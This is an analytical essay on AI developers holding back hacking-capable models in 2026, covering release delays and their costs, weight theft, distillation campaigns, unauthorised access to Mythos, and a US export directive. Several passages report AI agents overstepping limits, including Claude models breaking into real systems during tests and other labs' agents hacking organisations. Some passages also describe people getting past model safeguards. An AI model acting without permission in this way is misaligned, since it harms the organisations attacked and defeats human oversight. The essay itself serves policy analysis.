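Outsiders can see when a model goes on sale, but not when its developer meant to sell it, so a company could pass off a technical problem as caution. Anthropic's share prospectus supports its account of the training delay, but nothing comparable supports the 14-day rule. Tech Trenches points out that nobody has said who checks that the 14 days are observed or who records which jobs used the new model. The rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

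An outside evaluator could do that checking. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Amodei warns in an essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

### What Anthropic says it gave up

In October Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, listed Anthropic decisions he thought conflicted with its safety mission. They included deals for $500 billion of computing power and the weakening of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially and made AI safer (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*).

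He wrote that releasing Mythos to everyone "would have been much more economically rational" and that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In return, he said, many companies had secured their systems before hacking models became widely available. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints the reply in full. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions were costly, but thinks other considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced several of them.

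The hold probably hurt Anthropic's sales more than its capabilities, since its staff could keep using Mythos. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and for nearly seven weeks it could sell that model to anyone while Anthropic limited a stronger one to its partners. Anthropic lost sales in those weeks, though Amodei has not estimated how much.

Delays also take up staff time. In the summer Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in November the company began moving more than 100 additional people to safety and security work, including several of its most senior capability research leaders.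 One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argued that these transfers made the November announcement more than a delay. That seems right, because Anthropic can make up a postponed training run later but can't recover the researchers' time.

### Revenue during the Mythos hold

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% on the second quarter, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second.

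Revenue therefore grew about two and a half times in the quarter that the Mythos hold mostly covered. It grew by less than half in the next quarter, when the public could buy Fable 5. The hold evidently didn't stop Anthropic from growing, but revenue might have grown faster without it. If an April release would have added a tenth to second-quarter revenue, the hold cost about $1.2 billion, or twelve times the credits Anthropic had promised Glasswing partners.

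Anthropic's slower third quarter had other likely causes. Mowshowitz mentions users' dislike of several Opus models, concerns about how long Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data, seasonal demand, and the strength of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gained on Anthropic that quarter despite having delayed Astra by about four weeks, which suggests that a delay of that length can matter less than the quality of the model.

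The prospectus also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but this has little to do with holds. Mowshowitz attributes it to an accounting rule that made Anthropic revalue notes held by investors as its value rose. By his reading, Anthropic had positive cash flow for those months and $131 billion on hand, so it could easily afford to sell a model late.

Anthropic's bills are growing, though. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. One deal, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, or about $4.3 billion over six weeks. Anthropic would lose that much only if the machines sat idle. It can use them to serve customers or run other research, so delaying one training run costs much less than the computers set aside for it.

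### What the prospectus told investors

Before a company sells shares to the public, it must publish a prospectus that lists the risks to investors. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June and filed the public version on 26 October. The public version has 335 pages, 93 of them on risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

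The passage about the training delay is one of the risk disclosures in Anthropic's IPO filing. In it, Anthropic warns that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, as quoted by Tech Trenches. The warning is weak evidence of how large these effects are, because companies list what could go wrong partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common.

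The prospectus is more useful as evidence of what Anthropic is willing to do. Mowshowitz reads it as promising to accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but leaving the rest of pacing to the industry as a whole. He also says it treats having AI build better AI as the core of the business and claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Five weeks later, the company announced an open-ended release pause and the 14-day rule, adopting both unilaterally. This went somewhat further than Mowshowitz's reading suggests, although neither measure commits Anthropic to a long wait.

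### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on the day of Amodei's essay and closed up 15.9% at $106.45, according to WPXI. The rise suggests that investors did not expect the delays to do serious damage.

However, MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day. Funds that track those indexes had to buy Anthropic's shares regardless of what its chief executive had written. The stock had also been unusually volatile. Anthropic's market value was $2 trillion on its first day of trading and later settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News.

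Even without the index purchases, the rise would be weak evidence of how investors viewed the training delay, because they had been able to read about it in the prospectus for five weeks. The release pause and the staff transfers were newer. Comparing Anthropic's rise with those of other companies joining the same indexes and of other AI shares that day could help isolate their effect, but one day's trading in one company would still leave a wide margin of error. The rise is consistent with investors being unconcerned about the delays, but it doesn't show that the delays cost Anthropic little.

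### Other reasons to wait

Developers may have had reasons for waiting that they didn't emphasise. If so, a delay is weaker evidence that they would wait to help defenders.

Anthropic may have been short of computing capacity. According to a draft of the Mythos announcement leaked in late March, the model was very expensive to run, and the company wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release. At about the same time, Anthropic lowered usage limits at peak hours to manage demand. In April it agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, and in May it began signing agreements with SpaceXAI. Fable 5 went on sale in June.

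Anthropic could have sold Mythos at a high price to the few customers willing to pay it, so a capacity shortage does not fully explain the hold. The company also had new safeguards ready by June, so the timing doesn't show whether it had been waiting for capacity or for safeguards. But if the shortage was severe, the hold cost Anthropic little, since it could not have served many more customers anyway. That would weaken Amodei's claim to have made a sacrifice.

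The delay to its next model may have set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. SpaceXAI's full capacity should arrive in December, so a training run that starts in January may have more machines than one that started in November, though there is no public evidence that Anthropic meant to train on those machines. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in security. Mathur reports that the company's restricted computing clusters are meant to protect its underlying technology as well as its weights, and that it plans to move more research into similar environments to guard its algorithmic secrets.

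A run of incidents most likely explains the delays between August and October. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations, and it then paused some training for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Meta disclosed on 5 August that Muse had broken into another company during a security test, according to KTVU. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. These companies had a good reason to wait because their models had acted without permission, but that reason would have applied even if every outside organisation had been fully patched.

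Fear of regulation gives companies another reason to delay models. Anthropic's prospectus warns that a serious incident involving any company's model could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" for the whole industry. A developer could therefore delay a model to avoid causing such an incident, even if it did not care about helping defenders. This motive is hard for outsiders to detect, because a company that acts early never receives the regulatory order it feared.

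Critics also suspect Anthropic of seeking publicity. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic announced its confidential share filing on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026) and called for a coordinated slowdown three days later, on 4 June. Tech Trenches adds that Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's September essay and that Anthropic's shares began trading eleven days before the November one. It concedes that it cannot prove anyone planned the timing.

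The dates are weak evidence, because Anthropic has so many launches and filings that any essay would appear close to one. It launched Opus 5.5, filed its prospectus, released two more models and listed its shares within a little over eight weeks. The November essay came too late to raise the price of the $81 billion of shares Anthropic sold. The Mythos hold ended eight days after the confidential filing, so if the share offering affected the decision to end it, it may have shortened the hold.

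### Which practices rivals copied

Restricted access to hacking tools spread quickly. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April, and OpenAI soon had its own tiers for vetted defenders. In October, Anthropic opened a three-level programme that looks more like OpenAI's approach than its own first list of partners. Each company may have learned from the other. But Ee and Kraprayoon had proposed differential access a year earlier, and both companies were finishing models that raised the same problem, so they might have arrived at similar programmes independently.

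OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale while Anthropic's Mythos was still restricted, so it did not copy that delay. It did delay GPT-6 Astra in August, after its own tests and the Hugging Face attack. Z.ai also briefly held back GLM-5.3 that month. Anthropic's example may have made these delays easier to defend, but each developer had found a dangerous ability in its own model.

Sam Altman pledged in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion*. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with its evaluators, and that the White House accord several companies signed that month advocated similar steps. The accord makes Anthropic's influence harder to judge, because companies may have signed it to please the government. A better test than pledges would be how many companies have outside evaluators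 at work, and what those evaluators may see and publish.

OpenAI has also tried to set an example. In November it published figures on how the perplexity of its models had improved and asked other developers to do the same, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz). On the day of Amodei's second essay, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that OpenAI had echoed his call for guardrails. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment, which is easy to make while the danger is still in the future.

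Amodei's list includes practices that rivals did not copy. Anthropic refuses to sell to companies controlled from China, including those that operate through other countries. As far as he knows, it was the first frontier developer to do so and is still the only one, more than a year later. Anthropic's strict blocks on biological questions also affect legitimate researchers, and he says competitors sometimes exploit this by advertising their more permissive models. Mowshowitz says OpenAI is withdrawing its support for the chip export controls that Anthropic backs.

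Google kept releasing models through the autumn. Freedom Bunker reports that Neon, the last of its four Gemini 4 models, came out on 18 November, and that Google says Neon ranks first on an index of coding agents. According to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improving AI for Gemini's progress the day before Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in the same period.

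Rivals copied restricted access tiers for hacking capabilities, which they could still sell, and promised to accept evaluators, which costs little compared with training a model. They did not copy the practice of refusing customers, and Anthropic's decision to wait did not lead them to wait too. Each developer kept to its own timetable and slowed down when its own models caused alarm.

### The "race to the top"

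Amodei answers such criticism with the idea of a race to the top, in which recruits' choices gradually push other companies to copy careful practices. He distinguishes this from "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He says most people underestimate the effect because it is decentralised and often unannounced.

That makes the claim hard to test. A company that adopts a practice because candidates kept asking about it has no reason to say so. The best evidence would be a rival adopting a practice soon after Anthropic did, before any law required it and without an incident of its own. Amodei could help by naming a practice and saying when Anthropic began it and when recruits first mentioned it to a competitor. 2026 is a poor year for this test because the incidents of July and August gave every developer a reason to become more careful.

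Mowshowitz accepts that recruits put pressure on companies, but doubts that this pressure always reflects what they care about. People who want a job at Anthropic know what it likes to hear, so they may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them, which gives other companies a false impression of what attracts staff. His larger objection is that by staying at the front, Anthropic encourages others to build more capable models faster as well as to copy its safety practices. If those practices are still inadequate, everyone may end up worse off.

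Amodei believes a company's example works best when the company is in the lead, which also limits how long Anthropic can hold back a model. He allows that an example set from second place still works, but less powerfully. Calvin criticised a stronger claim from Anthropic, that "you can't do safety from second place". On that view, Anthropic would have to end a hold before a rival overtook it, even if hospitals and water companies had not finished patching.

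## Whether a held model can be kept from thieves

A rival can defeat a developer's hold by stealing the held model, without having to overtake the developer. Theft is unusually harmful during the hold because the thief gains an ability that few others have while defenders have patched only part of their software. A thief who copies the weights also escapes most of the safeguards, which run on the developer's servers. The copied model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo this with further training.

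### Copying, unauthorised use and distillation

Press reports of "leaked" or "stolen" models cover three different events. The most serious is copying the weights, because the developer can never get the copy back. The size of the weights helps defenders. Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, but one with 2 trillion weights stored at one byte each would take up 2 terabytes. A thief could send that out in under six hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need 23 days if the developer limited outgoing traffic from the system that stores the weights to one megabyte a second.

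In unauthorised use, an intruder sends requests to the running model without taking its weights, for example through a partner's account or a contractor's system. The developer can cut the intruder off once it notices, but it cannot erase the intruder's knowledge of any flaws already found.

Developers routinely use distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, to make cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can also distill a model without access to its weights, but this takes a great many answers and usually produces a weaker model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that models competitors make this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

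### What a hold changes

A developer that sells access to a model but keeps its weights secret has to guard those weights both before and after general release. Holding the model back changes who has access to it and how much a thief would gain by stealing it.

| Type of theft | During a hold | After general release |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Fewer copies to guard, but a stronger motive for states | More copies in more data centres, but customers can already buy much of the ability |
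| Unauthorised use | Few accounts, often with relaxed safeguards | Many accounts, mostly behind safeguards |
| Distillation | Difficult without a partner's access | Open to anyone with enough fake accounts |

Most of these differences favour holding the model, but states have more reason to steal a model they can't buy. A foreign intelligence service could buy a released model, though it might still want to steal a copy without safeguards. A longer hold also gives it more time to plan a theft.

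A restricted release also gives outside organisations access to the model. Project Glasswing's members send requests to the model but do not receive its weights, so someone who broke into a water company's systems could use the model but not copy its weights. The intruder would still have access to a version with fewer limits than the public one.

Organisations that test models are a particular weak point, because they need versions without safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models were running without cyber safeguards in an outside firm's misconfigured test environment. Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to "a failure of operational security". The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing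 reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Nobody stole a model, but the incidents show that a developer's control over its least restricted versions can depend on settings that another company chooses.

### RAND's security levels

The usual measure of how well weights are protected comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND. They identified 38 ways to attack weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. They then defined five security levels by the kinds of attacker each should probably stop.

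| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The top priorities of those states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

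States would probably make it a top priority to steal a model that finds flaws nobody else can find, so a developer holding one back needs at least SL4 security and arguably SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is a first attempt to turn SL5, the highest level, into requirements for data centres. It defines an SL5 system only as one that "could plausibly thwart" the best-equipped attackers, whose expertise may be years ahead of anything public.

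Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level and warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. If so, the levels will become harder to meet over time, since ten criminals with a strong hacking model might be able to do what took a hundred specialists in 2024.

Developers do not publish which of RAND's security levels they meet, according to *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights from the research organisation FAR.AI. Anthropic came closest in May 2025, when it adopted a stricter standard for Claude Opus 4. It said the standard protected against criminal groups and corporate spies, but did not claim it would stop a state that had singled the company out. That puts the standard somewhere near SL3 on RAND's scale.

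Anthropic had also tied stronger security to particular dangers. According to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, the triggers included a model that could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical or biological weapons and one that could do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. The article does not list hacking ability as a trigger, although that is what would make a thief want a model held for hardening.

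### Anthropic's measures in 2026

Anthropic's most direct defence against weight theft is its restricted computing clusters. The company has begun to require staff to use them for training and running its most sensitive models, according to Mynavi News. The rule matters more than the clusters themselves, because a single copy of a model kept on an ordinary machine for convenience would undo their protection.

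The clusters should also help against insiders, since fewer people can reach the weights. Anthropic's share prospectus names nation-states and company insiders as possible thieves. According to CBS News, it also says that someone might take a job at Anthropic under a false identity, or that outsiders might pressure an employee into sharing secrets.

The 18,000 security issues that Anthropic has fixed in its internal systems are harder to interpret because, without a breakdown by severity, they could be many trivial mistakes or some serious ones. According to Mathur, Amodei says the scale is typical of what AI is uncovering across the industry. If so, laboratories that have searched less thoroughly probably have thousands of similar issues unfixed.

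Anthropic is also replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helps to write. Every outside component gives attackers a possible way in, because they can compromise its maker and reach all the maker's customers. A weakness of the new code is that fewer people outside the company will examine it. Investors took the essay's passage on this change as a commercial threat. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during trading on the day the essay was published, Mynavi News reported.

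Postponing pretraining, which Anthropic did partly to protect its weights, is the only measure that completely removes the risk of theft for as long as the delay lasts. A hold begins after training ends, when the weights already exist, so a developer that wants to hold a model safely has to finish its security work before training starts.

None of these measures fully protects what Anthropic's researchers know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that techniques for improving AI are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, unlike weights, which sit in one file. A short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of these techniques, and RAND counted 44 ways to steal them. A rival that learns how Anthropic trained a held model may be able to build its own sooner, which would shorten the hold even if no one stole the model.

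Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. A policy framework Anthropic published in June would write security requirements for model weights into law, with penalties for false statements, according to The Decoder. It would give developers 15 days to report a serious security incident to a government agency.

### The unauthorised use of Mythos

The best-documented breach of a held model happened at the start of the Mythos hold. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, a small group in a private Discord channel began using Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group found out where the model was running, partly from information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

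Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 23 April that the group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyber attacks, and still had access. Anthropic said it was "investigating a report" of access through a supplier's environment (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*). The wording suggests, but does not prove, that the company learned of the breach from journalists. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had reached its core systems.

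This was unauthorised use, with no sign that anyone copied the weights, but it is still a poor result for a restricted release. Without exceptional skill, the group had access for about two weeks to a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell. A criminal group with the same access could have searched for flaws in widely used software when Glasswing's partners had barely begun to patch. RAND's security levels for weights would not have captured the problem, because a developer can guard the weights well and still leave the running model open to a contractor's employee.

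Anthropic later required Glasswing members to meet security requirements before joining. These requirements address this kind of breach at the member's end, but do less to prevent one through Anthropic's own suppliers.

### Distillation campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax collected over 13 million, Moonshot AI 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026). The exchanges focused on coding, using software tools and reasoning. Companies that resell access supplied many of the accounts, and one of them ran more than 20,000 at once, mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests, and opened a new account whenever Anthropic closed one.

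That method depends on the model being on general sale. Each account sent about 670 requests on average, few enough for it to look like a busy customer. The same total spread across Glasswing's 200 members would be 80,000 requests each. A large firm scanning its own code might send that many, but Anthropic would know who the firm was and could ask about the requests.

In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) extended the accusation to six firms, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation. They report that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The British and American testing bodies published their results for Kimi K3 on 23 July, only 44 days after Fable 5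 went on sale, and Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off for part of that time.

If the agencies are right, the end of the Mythos hold quickly helped a rival, Moonshot. Mythos Preview is not on their list of models that Moonshot copied, as one would expect if holding a model protects it from distillation. Fable 5's safeguards may have limited the damage, since they pass security requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Moonshot would then have collected good examples of general programming but fewer good examples of hacking. That fits Kimi K3's weak results at writing Chrome exploits, although its training methods or computing power could also explain them.

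But a developer's hold does not protect its competitors' models. The agencies say that by mid-2026 Z.ai had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI began selling during the Mythos hold.

The agencies' account warrants some caution. They date DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list GPT-5 among the sources. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1, so either the dates or the list must be wrong. The accusations also don't measure how much Chinese AI depends on distillation, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains from distillation "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but Anthropic can't put a precise figure on them.

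Anthropic's defences include software that looks for suspicious patterns, stricter checks on the types of account that copiers favour, and changes to the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. The agencies also advise companies to share what they detect, and to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect copying. Altering answers could hurt defenders, because a security researcher flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it. Klein says there is no "silver bullet". Vetting a short list of customers protects a model better than anything a developer can do after general release.

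### Whether theft defeats a hold

Critics can argue that a hold favors attackers if the model is stolen. A state that copied the weights in the first month could search for flaws without limits while honest companies waited for the public version. The developer would believe it had gained time for patching, and might lengthen the hold because nothing seemed to have gone wrong.

This is a serious argument, but the theft would not make the model available to everyone. A state that steals a hacking model has good reason to keep it to itself, so the hold would still protect hospitals and supermarkets from ordinary criminals. States do lose their secrets, though. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA. A month later the WannaCry malware used one of them to disrupt British hospitals, although Microsoft had patched the flaw it exploited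 in March.

The cost of running a stolen model would be little obstacle to a state. A 2-terabyte model would need at least 11 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, or about two servers. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for taking over AISI's hardest network was $168, and even at ten times that price, a thief could attack a thousand such networks for less than $2 million.

Limited computing power would hinder large-scale use of a stolen model more than targeted use. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate on behalf of Anthropic that the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that far more of them existed. Anthropic was lobbying for chip controls at the time. Even if those figures are right, a Chinese agency would have enough chips to use the model against selected targets, while a company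 trying to sell it to millions of customers might not.

A developer that detects a theft could warn software makers, give the model to many more defenders at once, and release a safeguarded version sooner. It could decide on these steps before the hold begins and tell its partners about them. But a theft may be hard to detect, because a careful thief would use the copy sparingly and the attacks might look like any others. The Mythos group was neither a state nor especially secretive about using the model, and it still had access after two weeks.

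The best reply to the critics is that a stolen model gives a thief less advantage the later it is stolen. If open-weight models match the held model after seven months, a thief who copies it after one month has a six-month advantage, while one who copies it after six months has a one-month advantage. Defenders will also have patched more by then. A developer therefore gains most by having its strongest security in place on the first day, when Anthropic's arrangements for Mythos failed.

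A thief can use a stolen model to enter many networks in a few weeks and stay there after the software has been patched. Flaws the thief finds in old equipment may remain useful for years.

Only the theft risk that a hold adds should count against it. As an invented example, suppose a state has an 8% chance of copying the weights over four months if the model is on sale, and a 10% chance if it is on hold, because the state tries harder. Holding the model then adds two percentage points of risk, though the gap could be larger for a model that a state badly wants. A developer with weak security should worry more about having trained the model at all than about when to sell it.

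## How Washington moved from acceleration to intervening in releases

Developers chose most of the delays of 2026, but the American government imposed one in June, when an export order led Anthropic to switch off its newest models three days after releasing them. The administration had spent the previous year and a half removing rules on AI, and only ten days earlier it had said it had no plan to license models.

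### Less federal power in 2025

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training the largest models to tell the Commerce Department about the training and share the results of their safety tests. It didn't let any official postpone a release. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the government's right to advance notice of powerful models. Three days later he told agencies to review and undo what they had done under it. The AGORA database entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists Biden's order as defunct.

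Biden's order also led to a small unit in the Commerce Department, the US AI Safety Institute, that tested models before release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and developers kept giving it models to test under agreements with it.

In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House proposed that CAISI and its partners test frontier models for national security risks, including cyber attacks, but did not propose delaying a release if the results were bad. The same day, Trump signed an order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), to ensure that countries around the world adopt American AI. Eleven months later, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of the country's most capable models.

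Some states had begun to regulate frontier models themselves, and the December 2025 order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It gave federal agencies no power over release dates either. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that after the order, the department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. If the department's lawsuits succeed, they could limit what states such as California and New York may require of developers.

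### How 90 days became 30

Claude Mythos Preview changed the discussion in the spring of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned order, and an early, unsigned draft would have required government review before release. A later draft, from May, would have given the government 90 days of access to a model.

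The White House planned to sign the order on 21 May and had already invited leading AI executives when it abruptly postponed the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). On 2 June, Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit. Lennett calls the two texts nearly identical, so the shorter period was probably the main change.

The best available explanation for the postponement is second-hand. Your AI Reference (2026), a news digest, cites the Council on Foreign Relations as saying that the administration withdrew the May draft because it might make the United States less competitive with China. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds a domestic reason, reporting that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, made sure the order was voluntary and created no licensing regime because he feared that the largest laboratories would capture the regulator. These reasons are compatible,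 but they support different policies, since a treaty with China could address the worry about competitiveness but not Sacks's objection.

### What the order of 2 June provides

The table lists the parts of White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) that matter most for release timing.

| Section | Provision | Effect on timing |
|---|---|---|
| 2(c)(iii) | CISA helps federal agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate | Could let more defenders start early |
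| 2(d) | The Treasury forms a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for flaws, checks them and sets priorities for patches | Could speed up repairs |
| 3(a) | The director of the NSA, the signals intelligence agency, uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models" | Determines which models the framework covers |
| 3(b)(ii) | Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | Could add up to 30 days |
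| 3(b)(iii) | Developers and the government choose those partners together | Determines who can start patching first |
| 3(c) | Nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance | No power to make a developer wait |
| 5(a)(i) | Agencies keep their existing legal powers | Leaves other ways to stop a release |

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", meaning organisations like the members of Project Glasswing. The government would therefore get the model first, then the partners, then the public. Press reports often described the period instead as 30 days before public release.

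This sequence could hurt the defenders whom a hold is meant to help. In the earlier worked example with a 90-day half-life, fixes shipped from day 90, and 21% of machines were patched by the end of a four-month lead. If partners start 30 days later and rivals' progress doesn't slow, the first fixes ship on the day the lead ends, so no machines are patched before then. With a seven-month lead, the share patched falls from 60% to 50%. The 90-day period in the May draft would have hurt defenders far more, so cutting it to 30 days may have helped them even if officials did it for competitive reasons.

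Developers can avoid some of that loss by overlapping their own testing with the government's period. The government could also use its early access to search for flaws and pass them to software makers through the clearinghouse. But the order does not connect early access to the clearinghouse, and its confidentiality requirements and limits on the use of early access could hinder this.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), developers "may—but are not required to" give early access. The order sets no consequence for a model that does badly in the classified tests. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) still advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules, and noted that the voluntary framework could become the basis for more substantial oversight.

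Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, worried that officials could use their role in choosing partners to harm companies that had fallen out with the administration. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and the company had sued.

The disclaimer in section 3(c) means only that section 3 can't be the legal basis for a licensing regime. It doesn't forbid officials to require a licence under another law, and section 5 preserves their power to do so.

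### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners on 9 June. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, it received a Commerce Department directive. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written to Amodei that the company would need a licence to export or re-export either model, transfer it within the United States, or give any foreign national access.

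Lutnick's directive relied on export controls, which govern sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. They also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). The department's controls normally rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it act without the public notice and comment that most new regulations need and removes many of the usual grounds for challenging an agency in court. This explains how the government could act within hours, although Anthropic says the directive cited national security authorities only in general terms.

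CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time. Even its own foreign employees lost access. Anthropic's older models stayed on sale.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Cyber Security News (2026), Amazon executives and NSA reviewers raised concerns, including that the models would reach people who should not have them.

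An unnamed official told Axios that the administration sent the letter after failing to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems had been hardened, perhaps within a few weeks. This is the closest the American government has come to ordering a delay for cyber hardening. A few weeks is plausible for federal agencies, given CISA's patching deadlines, but hospitals and water companies would need much longer.

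Anthropic did not address the claim that it had refused to pause. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that it had received only verbal evidence and that other models on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had tested the safeguards with the government and Britain's AISI in the weeks before launch, so officials had some idea of what it was about to release.

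Anthropic's account is the better documented of the two. Anthropic later named the weaker models that had matched Fable 5's results, and said CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were very strong. But Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, and it was the one reporting CAISI's opinion. The official was anonymous, and the government has not published its evidence. Both sides agree that someone got past a safeguard, but they disagree about whether that justified withdrawing a model that hundreds of millions of people could use.

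The order was badly designed for hardening, whatever the size of the risk. It shut off both the public model and Mythos 5, which Glasswing's partners were using to find flaws. Attackers could still use GPT-5.5. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, but foreign Glasswing partners had to wait longer.

### How the suspension ended

Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei took a hands-off role. Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns. Anthropic was preparing its stock market listing, which gave it a strong reason to settle quickly.

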